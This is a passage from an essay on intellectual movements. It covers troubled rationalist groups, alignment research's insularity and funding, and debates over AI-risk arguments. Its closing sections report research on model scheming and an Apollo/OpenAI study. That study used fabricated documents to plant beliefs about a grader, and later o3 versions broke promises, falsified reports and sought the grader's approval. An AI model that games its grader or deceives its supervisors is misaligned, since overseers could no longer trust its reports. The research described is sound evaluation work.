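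The comparison would also have to account for age. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021), which used 1.5 million preprints, found that as a field develops, its articles steadily cite more of the field's own earlier work. Some inward citation is therefore a normal effect of having a literature to cite, and a forty-year-old school will look more insular than a new one even if its members are equally open. The study covered only the 72 of 175 fields with enough data on their rise and fall, so it too probably missed many fields that never grew.

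For movements, the hard part is compiling the list. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel pointed out that sociologists of protest had built theirs by coding newspaper reports of strikes, boycotts and marches. He thought that publication records and software that sorts texts by topic might help build a similar list of intellectual movements. A researcher could also start from every new journal or society that announced a distinct doctrine in a given period, whether or not it lasted. One team would then code the features from documents of the first ten years, with the names and later history removed. Another would judge what outsiders still used after thirty years. Both teams would have to write down their rules before seeing any results.

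The sample would need to be large. Suppose that 20 percent of movements without some feature leave lasting work, compared with 40 percent of those with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, a researcher would need about 80 movements of each kind. If the rates are 2 and 4 percent, which may be more realistic for new schools of thought, the researcher would need more than 1,100 of each.

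## What went wrong in some groups around the rationalist community?

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, the rationalist community's founding essays, in the late 2000s, and LessWrong opened in 2009 to continue the discussion. From 2012, readers who wanted to practice could attend workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). At each workshop, about 25 guests spent four and a half days learning techniques and trying them on their own problems. One technique was to work on an important problem for five minutes, timed by a clock, as soon as they noticed it. About 1,900 people have attended a program of that length or longer, according to *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025) by Anna Salamon, who often ran the center.

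Korzybski had also offered ordinary people a method for thinking more clearly, but the Sequences raised larger hopes. Ozy Brennan writes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that the Sequences implied someone had worked out an art of thinking better. By their account, anyone who learned it could become brilliant, successful and happy, and join a small elite that would shape humanity's future. Brennan, who is a rationalist, says these claims are false.

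### The center's survey of its guests

CFAR did try to find out what its workshops achieved. Dan Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* covers 196 people who filled in a survey shortly before a workshop, 135 of whom filled in another about a year later. The table gives some of the average changes (d), in standard deviations of the pre-workshop scores.

| Measure | Change (d) | Statistically significant? |
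|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| A reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Of the 24 measures, 13 improved significantly. The two largest improvements were on questions CFAR wrote itself, and Keys warns that the workshops may have taught people which answers sound good.

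The measures closest to rationality gave the least evidence of improvement. Keys tested for three common biases and found no significant sign of them in the group as a whole, so the survey could not show a reduction. The survey also included a puzzle. Jack, who is married, looks at Anne, and Anne looks at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. Half the guests got the puzzle before the workshop, and 34 percent of them solved it. The other half got it afterwards, and 43 percent solved it. With about 60 people in each half, a gap of less than about 17 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

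The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to make people who wanted to attend wait a year. Keys checked in other ways whether participants would have improved anyway. People who answered the second survey after 15 months had not improved more than people who answered after six, and conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at the participants' age. These checks help, but they don't rule out that people may sign up when their lives are going badly and then recover. Keys asked the staff about this, and they thought participants tended to arrive at a slight high point. The study gives some evidence that participants felt better about their lives and work a year later, and almost none that they reasoned better.

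Salamon (2022), in *Comment reply*, gives her guesses about why CFAR got less far than she had hoped. Techniques stayed in the curriculum if the instructors believed in them and the students liked them and seemed to change. Whether a technique helped anyone solve a hard problem outside the workshop counted for much less, because checking this was slow and unrewarding.

One example is internal double crux, a technique Salamon developed. A person holds a conversation between what they believe in the abstract and what they actually expect to happen, until the two agree. Salamon featured it prominently in workshops on AI risks, largely because it often persuaded people to take those risks seriously. She later concluded that people often used it to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe. One man, burned out by work on AI safety, felt much better after a session with her, returned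 to the work, and burned out again about a year later.

CFAR also had a financial reason to value persuasion. Salamon wrote in 2025 that most of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, an early alignment organization, or because they expected it to help in some other way. CFAR held a workshop again in November 2025, with part-time instructors who no longer depend on it for their whole income and sense of purpose.

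### Leverage Research

Unlike CFAR's guests, who went home after a few days, members of the smaller groups Brennan investigated often lived or worked together for years. Brennan interviewed ten people associated with these groups and knew many of them personally, including former partners and the father of a child's best friend. These ties helped people speak frankly, though an outsider might have asked harder questions about the community as a whole. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community that have had very strange beliefs, and some of those groups did no harm.

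Geoff Anders led Leverage Research, a nonprofit founded in 2011. His psychological theory, Connection Theory, was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Members used it for "charting," in which they diagrammed a person's mental processes to find and fix problems. They combined this with "belief reporting," in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan describes how someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even though the report reflected only a passing irritation.

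When the theory proved incomplete, members tried bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through subconscious signals such as tiny facial expressions, and at first they called these processes "demons" metaphorically. Over time many took the occult more literally. Deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around other people's beliefs about magic. Factions eventually fought one another with occult rituals, and the original organization broke up in 2019.

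In *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous friend of several members described how Leverage was organized. Perhaps half the members lived in the same building. Members signed agreements that barred them from publishing almost anything, and one was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics without permission. Paid members had regular sessions with a trainer who judged their work and acted as their therapist. Psychoanalytic institutes had once created a similar conflict by having training analysts report on their own patients. Members also believed that no other organization had a real chance of saving the world, which gave them a strong reason to stay.

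The secrecy also kept outsiders from testing Connection Theory. The anonymous author knew people outside Leverage who said charting had helped them greatly, and people inside who said extensive charting had left them with a fragmented sense of self that was hard to reverse. Perhaps charting is safer in small amounts, or with a coach who has no power over the client's job, but nobody ran a controlled trial to find out.

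Former members and visitors disagree about how bad Leverage was. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published a long critical account in 2021. In the online discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a man who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 confirmed much of her account, but said he had not come across secrecy agreements or talk of demons. He said members worked about 80 hours a week and planned to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk, and he rated their output at about 2 out of 10.

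Another former employee remembered kind, thoughtful colleagues and the best intellectual environment of their life, and said the worst part was hostility from outside, including hate mail. The anonymous author also knew people on both sides and was unsure whether Leverage had done more good or harm. Leverage's staff called the 2019 break a major restructuring and turned to studying how sciences begin.

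### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, drew on a roleplaying game, *Mage: The Ascension*, for a system that was supposed to free members from social norms. He was thought to understand it best, which gave him a lot of control over them. Brennan calls him an alleged rapist and reports that members spoke of sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. In *Brent Dill*, the blogger defenderofthebasic calls the accusations a made-up story that nobody has bothered to check. The blogger openly sides with Dill, so this denial is little evidence that the accusations are false.

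One interviewee thought Dill's teaching did more damage than any of this. Dill said that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and whenever somebody outside the camp was popular or well respected, he explained how that person was exploiting others. It took the interviewee a long time to trust people again. Members who believed Dill also had a reason to dismiss outsiders' criticism of him.

In the discussion of Curzi's account, a former CFAR employee said the center's public position was that it had not known about Dill's abuses, had acted quickly once it did, and should have noticed sooner. Another participant alleged that CFAR's leaders had noticed harm and tolerated it.

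### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists who follow the ideas of Ziz LaSota, a blogger. She came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 hoping to work on the dangers of AI. News reports link the group to six deaths, and the police have connected members to homicide investigations in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. LaSota rejects the name "Zizian," according to Newsday. The main cases are as follows:

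- In Maryland, LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank face state charges of trespassing and of illegally possessing guns and drugs.
- LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive, and a charge of obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents. AP reported early in 2026 that the federal judge had ordered an evaluation of her mental competence. On November 12, Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported that she would act as her own lawyer.
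- In Vermont, Teresa Youngblut faces a possible death sentence over the fatal shooting of a Border Patrol agent in January 2025. According to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026), her lawyers complained in July that prosecutors had shared little of their evidence after 18 months.
- In California, two members named Dao and Leatham are charged with the attempted murder of Curtis Lind, the group's landlord. Courthouse News reports that Dao opposes a joint trial. Prosecutors accuse another man, Maximilian Snyder, of later murdering Lind, who was the main witness in that case.

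Early in 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven Zizians were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. In February, Scolforo and Whittle (2026) reported in *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* that one of them had left a Maryland jail on bail.

Brennan thinks the violence came from a belief about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Zizians had argued for years that a person should always escalate when threatened. The usual argument for this rule is that nobody bothers to threaten a person who is certain to fight back. But if fighting is ten times as bad for that person as giving in, the rule helps only if it prevents more than nine tenths of threats. It can't deter people who don't know about it, and a landlord or a police officer probably wouldn't.

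Brennan admits that this account is speculative, because the Zizians have no former members to interview. Its best support is the case of Snyder, who seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. Trials may establish what each person did but leave their motives unclear.

### Long talks and outside goals

Brennan asked people what their daily lives in the groups had been like. Those from dysfunctional groups described endless talk about psychology and one another. One recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether taking the last chip showed a selfish intention to let down your comrades. People from Benton House, the first rationalist group house, said they had learned to drive, found a programming job or helped someone immigrate. Brennan concluded that groups tended to stay functional when they had goals in the outside world, but not when they spent their time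 on long conversations about their own psychology.

Brennan argues that any small conflict can seem both profoundly important and impossible to solve after enough hours spent on it. Members feel guilty when they fall short, and they come to see outsiders who fall short as untrustworthy. Without a goal that people either reach or fail to reach, nothing corrects their beliefs about one another. Brennan adds that rationalists' clearest successes, such as taking COVID-19 seriously early, were about events in the world, not human nature.

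One of three other things that made matters worse, in Brennan's view, is that rationalists admire people who act on the full implications of their beliefs, even when this means breaking rules. That is useful if the belief is right, but dangerous if it is a mistaken theory of how to treat people. Many academics think that abusive groups control people mainly through isolation, lost sleep and manipulation, and that beliefs are mostly rationalizations. But most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their beliefs had been the main cause. They know what they believed, but people are not always good judges of what kept them in a group.

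Distrust of experts also played a part. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, said that rationalists who reject mainstream science may conclude that they should work everything out for themselves, which some cannot do well. Others look for somebody who seems to have thought harder than they have and, in Taylor's words, "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

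Finally, most people in the dysfunctional groups were vulnerable because of problems such as mental illness, past abuse, unemployment or barely having enough money for rent. Transgender people were especially likely to join, often after their families had cut them off. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, thought that people with somewhere else to go had better experiences because they could push back or leave. But vulnerability cannot be the whole explanation. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, and he believed just as strongly that the future depended on his getting out of bed, but he came away with skills and a steadier life.

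### Chance, California or a few bad people?

Any large subculture will contain some bad groups, and the rationalists may have no more than their share, but nobody has the figures to tell. In the discussion of Curzi's account, one participant guessed in 2021 that there were about 50 small groups among rationalists and effective altruists, a closely linked community that tries to do the most good with its money and careers. Brennan's half dozen would be 12 percent of that, but the two counts probably cover different kinds of groups, and nobody has a comparable figure for yoga studios, churches or political organizations. The same participant thought rationalist and effective altruist groups were generally better than many religious and intense political ones. Rationalists also write a lot online about their own failures, which probably makes their bad groups easier to find.

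Chance cannot explain the differences inside Leverage, however. Its research groups shared a leader, a theory and a city, but Brennan's interviewees said that some stayed basically normal while others fell apart. The groups with practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency called Reserve, did better than those that held ten-hour sessions using Connection Theory. This comparison is the best evidence for Brennan's explanation because the groups were otherwise so similar. But members were not randomly assigned, so people in distress may have been drawn to the psychological work. Conflict may also have led to the long sessions, since people who are already in conflict spend more time talking about it. The interviewees also knew how each group had turned out when they described it, which may have biased their accounts.

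Long conversations about inner life are also common in the Bay Area. Brennan mentions Esalen, a retreat center on the California coast, and Circling, a practice in which people talk about how they are experiencing one another. Salamon thinks CFAR ran into much the same trouble as self-help movements since the 1960s. Local culture may explain where rationalists got the habit, which is compatible with Brennan's account of the harm it did. Leverage started in Brooklyn before it moved to Oakland, so its program was not simply a local product, though the talk of demons seems to have come later.

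Individual offenders explain what went wrong at Black Lotus better than what went wrong at Leverage. One Black Lotus member said that when Dill, the leader, was away, the camp was fine and gave him experiences he still cherishes. Another had been stuck in a dead-end job for years until Dill put him in charge of building the camp, and he found that he could manage a dozen people. Building the camp was a demanding practical goal, but it did not protect the group from Dill. At Leverage, interviewees insisted that no single person was to blame. One described a trainer who broke people down in six-hour sessions and could not sleep because of the panic attacks the sessions caused.

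Brennan's explanation also needs a narrower definition of an outside goal. Leverage's members wanted to take over the government of the United States or the world, and CFAR's staff wanted to save humanity from AI. Salamon had hoped that this goal would keep her work honest, but it took far too long to see whether a technique was helping, while she could see within days whether a workshop had impressed people. A goal like learning to drive is a better safeguard because the learner soon finds out whether it has worked.

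Brennan gives CFAR more credit than Salamon does. CFAR tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and kept those that seemed to leave participants happier and better off. Brennan thinks these habits helped it avoid Leverage's fate. Short sessions with strangers probably limited the harm instructors could do, but they were less useful for finding out whether a technique improved anyone's reasoning, because people can leave happier without thinking any better. Salamon describes a danger that CFAR shared with Leverage. If a group accepts that certain people can fix others' psychological problems, and that anything hindering the cause is probably such a problem, leaders gain power over members' private thoughts.

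### How much did Yudkowsky have to do with it?

Several of Brennan's interviewees said that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, but Brennan thinks Yudkowsky has little interest in running one. He stayed out of community organizing, from Benton House to Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong and a conference center. Brennan also says that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation, and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. Brennan is an insider, but the accounts of Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians don't describe Yudkowsky directing any of these groups.

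Yudkowsky had more influence than his distance from organizing suggests. Salamon says that she began working on CFAR at his suggestion, and that CFAR descended from the Sequences. At workshops for computer scientists between 2018 and 2020, which were partly meant to recruit for MIRI, she sometimes offered her best guess at his views on AI. She often kept quiet about her own views when they went against MIRI's and seemed likely to be wrong.

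Yudkowsky had also proposed a safeguard that the center mostly failed to apply. In an essay that Salamon cites, he argued that anyone who teaches rationality should also do something difficult outside teaching, and that nobody should earn more respect for teaching than for that other work. Leverage's trainers would have struggled to meet this rule, because their main achievement was their skill at changing one another.

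Hubbard and Rand kept control over who could speak for their doctrines, which led to purges and lawsuits. Yudkowsky mostly did not try to, so nobody had to obey him and nobody could expel a group for misusing his ideas. Brennan thinks that many people who joined the community through the Sequences wanted a trustworthy authority to remake their thinking and give them a part in saving humanity. They were disappointed to find ordinary people whose best techniques were already in a statistics course and a cognitive therapy workbook. Anders and Dill offered some of them the authority and sense of mission they wanted.

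## How far does alignment research depend on its founders, and how does it treat critics?

Yudkowsky left others to run the rationalist community, and alignment research has grown far too large for him to run. He founded the organization that became MIRI in 2000, and for years most academics considered the subject fringe. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces how alignment research spread. Bostrom brought it into philosophy with a 2003 paper about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a center at Berkeley in 2016. By then DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring people to work on alignment, with more money than universities could offer.

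The founders' institutions have since left most of the research to others. In early 2024 MIRI announced it would focus on persuading governments and the public, because its leaders no longer expected technical work to succeed in time. Oxford University closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute that April.

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, by a rough estimate, and about 1,100 did in 2025, including some 600 in technical research. Publications grew faster. The three leading machine learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, and a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

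Most of that growth came from outside the original network. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known safety organization or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16 percent. The true share is probably higher, because some papers don't acknowledge such help in the places the count checked. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of ideal agents that MIRI pioneered, accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 papers, while 657 are on interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Counting only conference papers understates MIRI's share somewhat, since its researchers often published on forums.

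### Who pays

Money is more concentrated than authorship. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these rough figures, as of November 1:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
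| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | About $32 million | About $93 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the 2025 total and may supply 54 percent in 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year, so the field depends on one couple even more than the table suggests.

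The founders have little direct say over this money. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are two of the fifteen people who evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons, which expects to hand out about 2 percent of the 2026 total. If anyone has taken over the founders' power to decide what the field works on, it is probably the grantmakers. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calling the boom in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributing it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own work in that branch, so not every lab stuck with the trend.

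Governments pay for a small part of alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which made its first 60 awards from a fund that the institute puts at £27 million. Its backers include AI companies. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and said that no single organization could make advanced AI safe.

### Who works with whom

Insularity can outlast a founder's influence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures insularity by co-authorship, comparing researchers in AI safety with those in AI ethics, which covers issues such as bias and discrimination. Of the roughly 20,700 authors in its data, the network includes only the 4,564 who wrote more than one paper, because including the rest would make the links too sparse to analyze. About 83 percent of the links were within one camp, and roughly 5 percent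 of the papers accounted for most of the links between the two.

If the two camps were the same size and researchers chose co-authors at random, half of the co-authorship links would fall within a camp, so 83 percent is a real divide. But researchers in any specialty mostly write with colleagues in that specialty. The figure also doesn't measure safety researchers' links with the rest of machine learning, or whether they defer to anyone.

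Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the alignment community produces and spreads its ideas through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, they concluded that the community's culture "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that members carry this culture into companies, universities and policy organizations. This is a fair warning that accepting a forecast can become a sign of belonging to the group. It does not show that any particular forecast is wrong, since people can hold a true belief for partly moral reasons.

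Their paper appeared in a journal issue on AI and power. Tech Policy Press quotes a passage from the issue saying that what computer scientists can publish about AI seems constrained by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists." The funding in the table is large enough to make this worth checking. But a critic who stops there has explained the field's views by its backers' interests without addressing its arguments.

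Researchers in the field often make the same complaint themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 of them, between March 2023 and February 2024, what mistakes their community had made. Their answers varied, but common ones were that it relied too much on theoretical argument, was too insular, put people off with extreme views, and did too little independent thinking. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but their answers show that members can make these criticisms under their own names.

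Alignment researchers also disagree with the founders about the size of the danger. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. Forty-four replied, and the median answer was 30 percent. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers from the wider AI field, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods. The surveys predate current AI systems and asked different questions, but they suggest that researchers who work on the founders' problem are less certain of disaster than the founders are.

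### Reasons for not publishing

Insularity shows most clearly in the reasons some researchers gave for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had urged people outside universities to publish in them. Transformer reports that in 2023 he listed the three reasons they usually gave him for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

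None of these reasons for skipping outside review shows that outside reviewers would have nothing useful to say, and the reply that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague is insular. Speed is a better reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to a three-year delay anywhere else. Peer review in machine learning is also so poor that some reviewers hand the job to chatbots.

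Many alignment researchers post on LessWrong and on its stricter offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. New members of the forum must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment is not enough. Members therefore certify one another to a mild degree, though anyone can read the forum and criticize it elsewhere.

Outsiders have been dismissive too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion." That suspicion may have been a reasonable way to decide what to read, but for years it also let academics avoid answering the field's arguments.

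In *Rat Traps*, Han makes a more careful criticism of rationalist writing as a whole. He describes a closed circle of blogs that cite one another and interpret Yudkowsky's Sequences almost piously. He says the community has become more a fandom than a cult, with the blogger Scott Alexander as the father whose approval everyone wants. Han read these blogs for years, liked many of them, and credits rationalists with loving self-criticism. But he presents no quantitative evidence, so his essay is one reader's impression.

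### A book and its reviewers

The largest recent test of how the field handles disagreement came in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not design a modern AI system part by part. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and they cannot tell from the numbers what it will pursue.
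2. Training toward a goal instills drives that merely went along with the goal during training. Natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people used their intelligence to invent sweeteners without calories.
3. A system far more capable than people would pursue its own odd ends, and everyone would die as a side effect.
4. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure of this kind would leave nobody to learn from it.

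They concluded that governments should ban such systems by treaty.

Some of the sharpest objections came from people who share their worry. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the alignment nonprofit Redwood Research, recommended the book to general readers as the best available introduction to the danger, but said it had not persuaded him of its thesis because it did not address counterarguments he thought crucial. One is that developers might use closely supervised systems of roughly human ability to do much of the alignment research before anyone builds something far stronger.

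William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, criticized the comparison with evolution. He argued that natural selection had no foresight and could not inspect its results, whereas developers can test a model in thousands of situations and retrain it. He also thought that a slightly misaligned system would not necessarily want to take over. He was disappointed that the authors had not engaged more with years of criticism of their older arguments.

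Yudkowsky and Soares had partly anticipated these objections. They argue that every test takes place while the system is still too weak to take over, and that engineers cannot be sure a method that works then will still work once the system is stronger. They also argue that an AI able to do the hard part of alignment research would already be dangerous. The dispute with Shlegeris therefore comes down to whether AI can do that research before it becomes dangerous, which neither side can settle by argument. The dispute with MacAskill depends on whether what researchers learn from weak systems carries over to strong ones.

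MIRI's staff replied to reviewers within days. Bensinger answered MacAskill, and his colleague Max Harms answered Clara Collier, who had argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the case depended on a sudden explosion in AI abilities that the book barely defended. Harms said it did not. The replies addressed the critics' arguments and appeared where the critics' friends would read them, whereas Freud chose to leave his opponents unanswered.

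In 2022 Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped invent the standard way of training models on human preferences, published a long list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky. It became one of LessWrong's highest-rated posts of the year. Peikoff asked people who agreed with Kelley to leave the Objectivist movement, but nobody seems to have asked Christiano's readers to leave alignment research.

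Both sides explained away some disagreement. The book includes a chapter on why experts might understate the danger, for example because they fear sounding alarmist. That may be true of some people, but it can't explain the views of Shlegeris or MacAskill, who say openly that AI could be catastrophic. Ignorance of the arguments is another possible explanation. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea, popularized by Bostrom, that systems with very different goals would all seek resources and protect themselves. The least worried experts knew the fewest such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read them, and an expert who has never heard the term may still have a good objection.

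*The Atlantic* ran Adam Becker's hostile review under a headline about the "useful idiots" of AI doomsaying. Becker also argued against the book's claims, but whether a warning helps AI companies has no bearing on whether it is true.

### Scheming and signing apes

The second dispute concerns evidence. Researchers at Apollo and elsewhere had reported that models sometimes scheme, meaning they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. In July 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this work to 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes learning sign language. The best-known skeptic of those experiments, Herbert Terrace, had taught a chimpanzee to sign himself and later concluded from video recordings that it was largely copying its teachers.

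Summerfield and colleagues said that research on scheming relied too much on anecdotes, described models too readily in human terms, and lacked a clear theory to test. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they added that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight community that already expected powerful AI soon, and that this made groupthink a constant risk.

That remark does attribute a finding to the researchers' motives, and it could be said of anyone who studies something they fear. It differs from Freud's talk of resistance because the critics also said what was wrong with the experiments and how to fix them, so a researcher who disliked the remark could still add a control group.

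### A test on o3

Some of the newer work has the controls the critics wanted. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o3 largely by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts at many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

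Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed:

1. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
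2. They trained one copy of the model on the first set and another copy on the second. The documents described only what each party liked, never how models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and counted how often each style appeared.

If a model follows its grader, its style should flip when the grader's supposed preference flips. They measured the flip as

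gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the other party does)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This scale keeps a change near 0 or 100 percent from looking smaller than it is. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

If the model were told only that the grader likes a style, it might reasonably guess that users like it too and adopt it to please them. Giving the grader and users opposing preferences removes that explanation. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither answer was better.

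Before trying this on o3, the researchers checked it on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, the users, or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. For the copy trained to please users, however, the comparison between users and the grader failed on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think this copy had learned its aim poorly and that the original model already tended to favor the grader. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

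They then tested four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at successive stages of one training run. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. Later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either one and an invented European law, the gap changed comparatively little. That comparison matters most, because all the gaps should have grown if later versions were merely better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on others.

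The same method worked on honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
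|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, the gap was again small in the early version and large in the late one.

These versions had no safety training, so the results show what reinforcement learning does when nobody corrects for it, and they are weak evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. The results also come from only a few kinds of task. Both beliefs made the early version keep its promise more often than it had before it read the documents, so the documents also had unintended effects, perhaps because so much material about honesty made honesty more salient.

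Outsiders need OpenAI's help to repeat the o3 experiment because the company has not released these versions of the model. But anyone with enough computing power can run the method on open models such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. On gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after a version of the model had learned to cheat on tests. On Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Hubbard's foundation had never reported a recovered engram, but skeptics of alignment research can check for themselves whether the effect appears.

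### Which founding claims this reaches

The o3 result supports a weak form of the second step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Training that rewarded good work produced a model whose honesty depended partly on its estimate of the grader's preferences. The result does not support the stronger form, in which training produces aims so strange that nobody could guess them, because the aim the researchers detected has a simple name and they knew what to look for.

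The founders would say that a model might please its grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues say their measure can't distinguish such a model from one that values the grader's approval for its own sake. The difference matters because the first kind of model would stop cooperating once its graders lost power over it.

Nobody has tested the remaining steps, which concern systems that do not yet exist. These include the claims that a much more capable system would find it worthwhile to take over, that safety methods proven on weaker systems would fail at that point, and that the first such failure would be final. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology depend on similar claims about the future, but alignment researchers are better placed because they can check whether earlier methods still work on each new generation of models. A long run of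 successes would make the founders' fears less likely but would not refute them, because the founders predict that the methods will fail only when a system is strong enough.

### The employer's power

Much of this evidence exists because an AI company allowed it. Psychoanalysts and Objectivists who offended a movement's leaders could lose patients, students or invitations. Alignment researchers at a company can lose their jobs, and with them access to the models they study. The employer that makes this decision also sells the models.

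A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research before publication, mostly for how it would look, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to pass review. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both spoke anonymously, and companies have good reasons to keep some research secret. But selective publication would distort outsiders' picture of the risks even if every published paper were sound.

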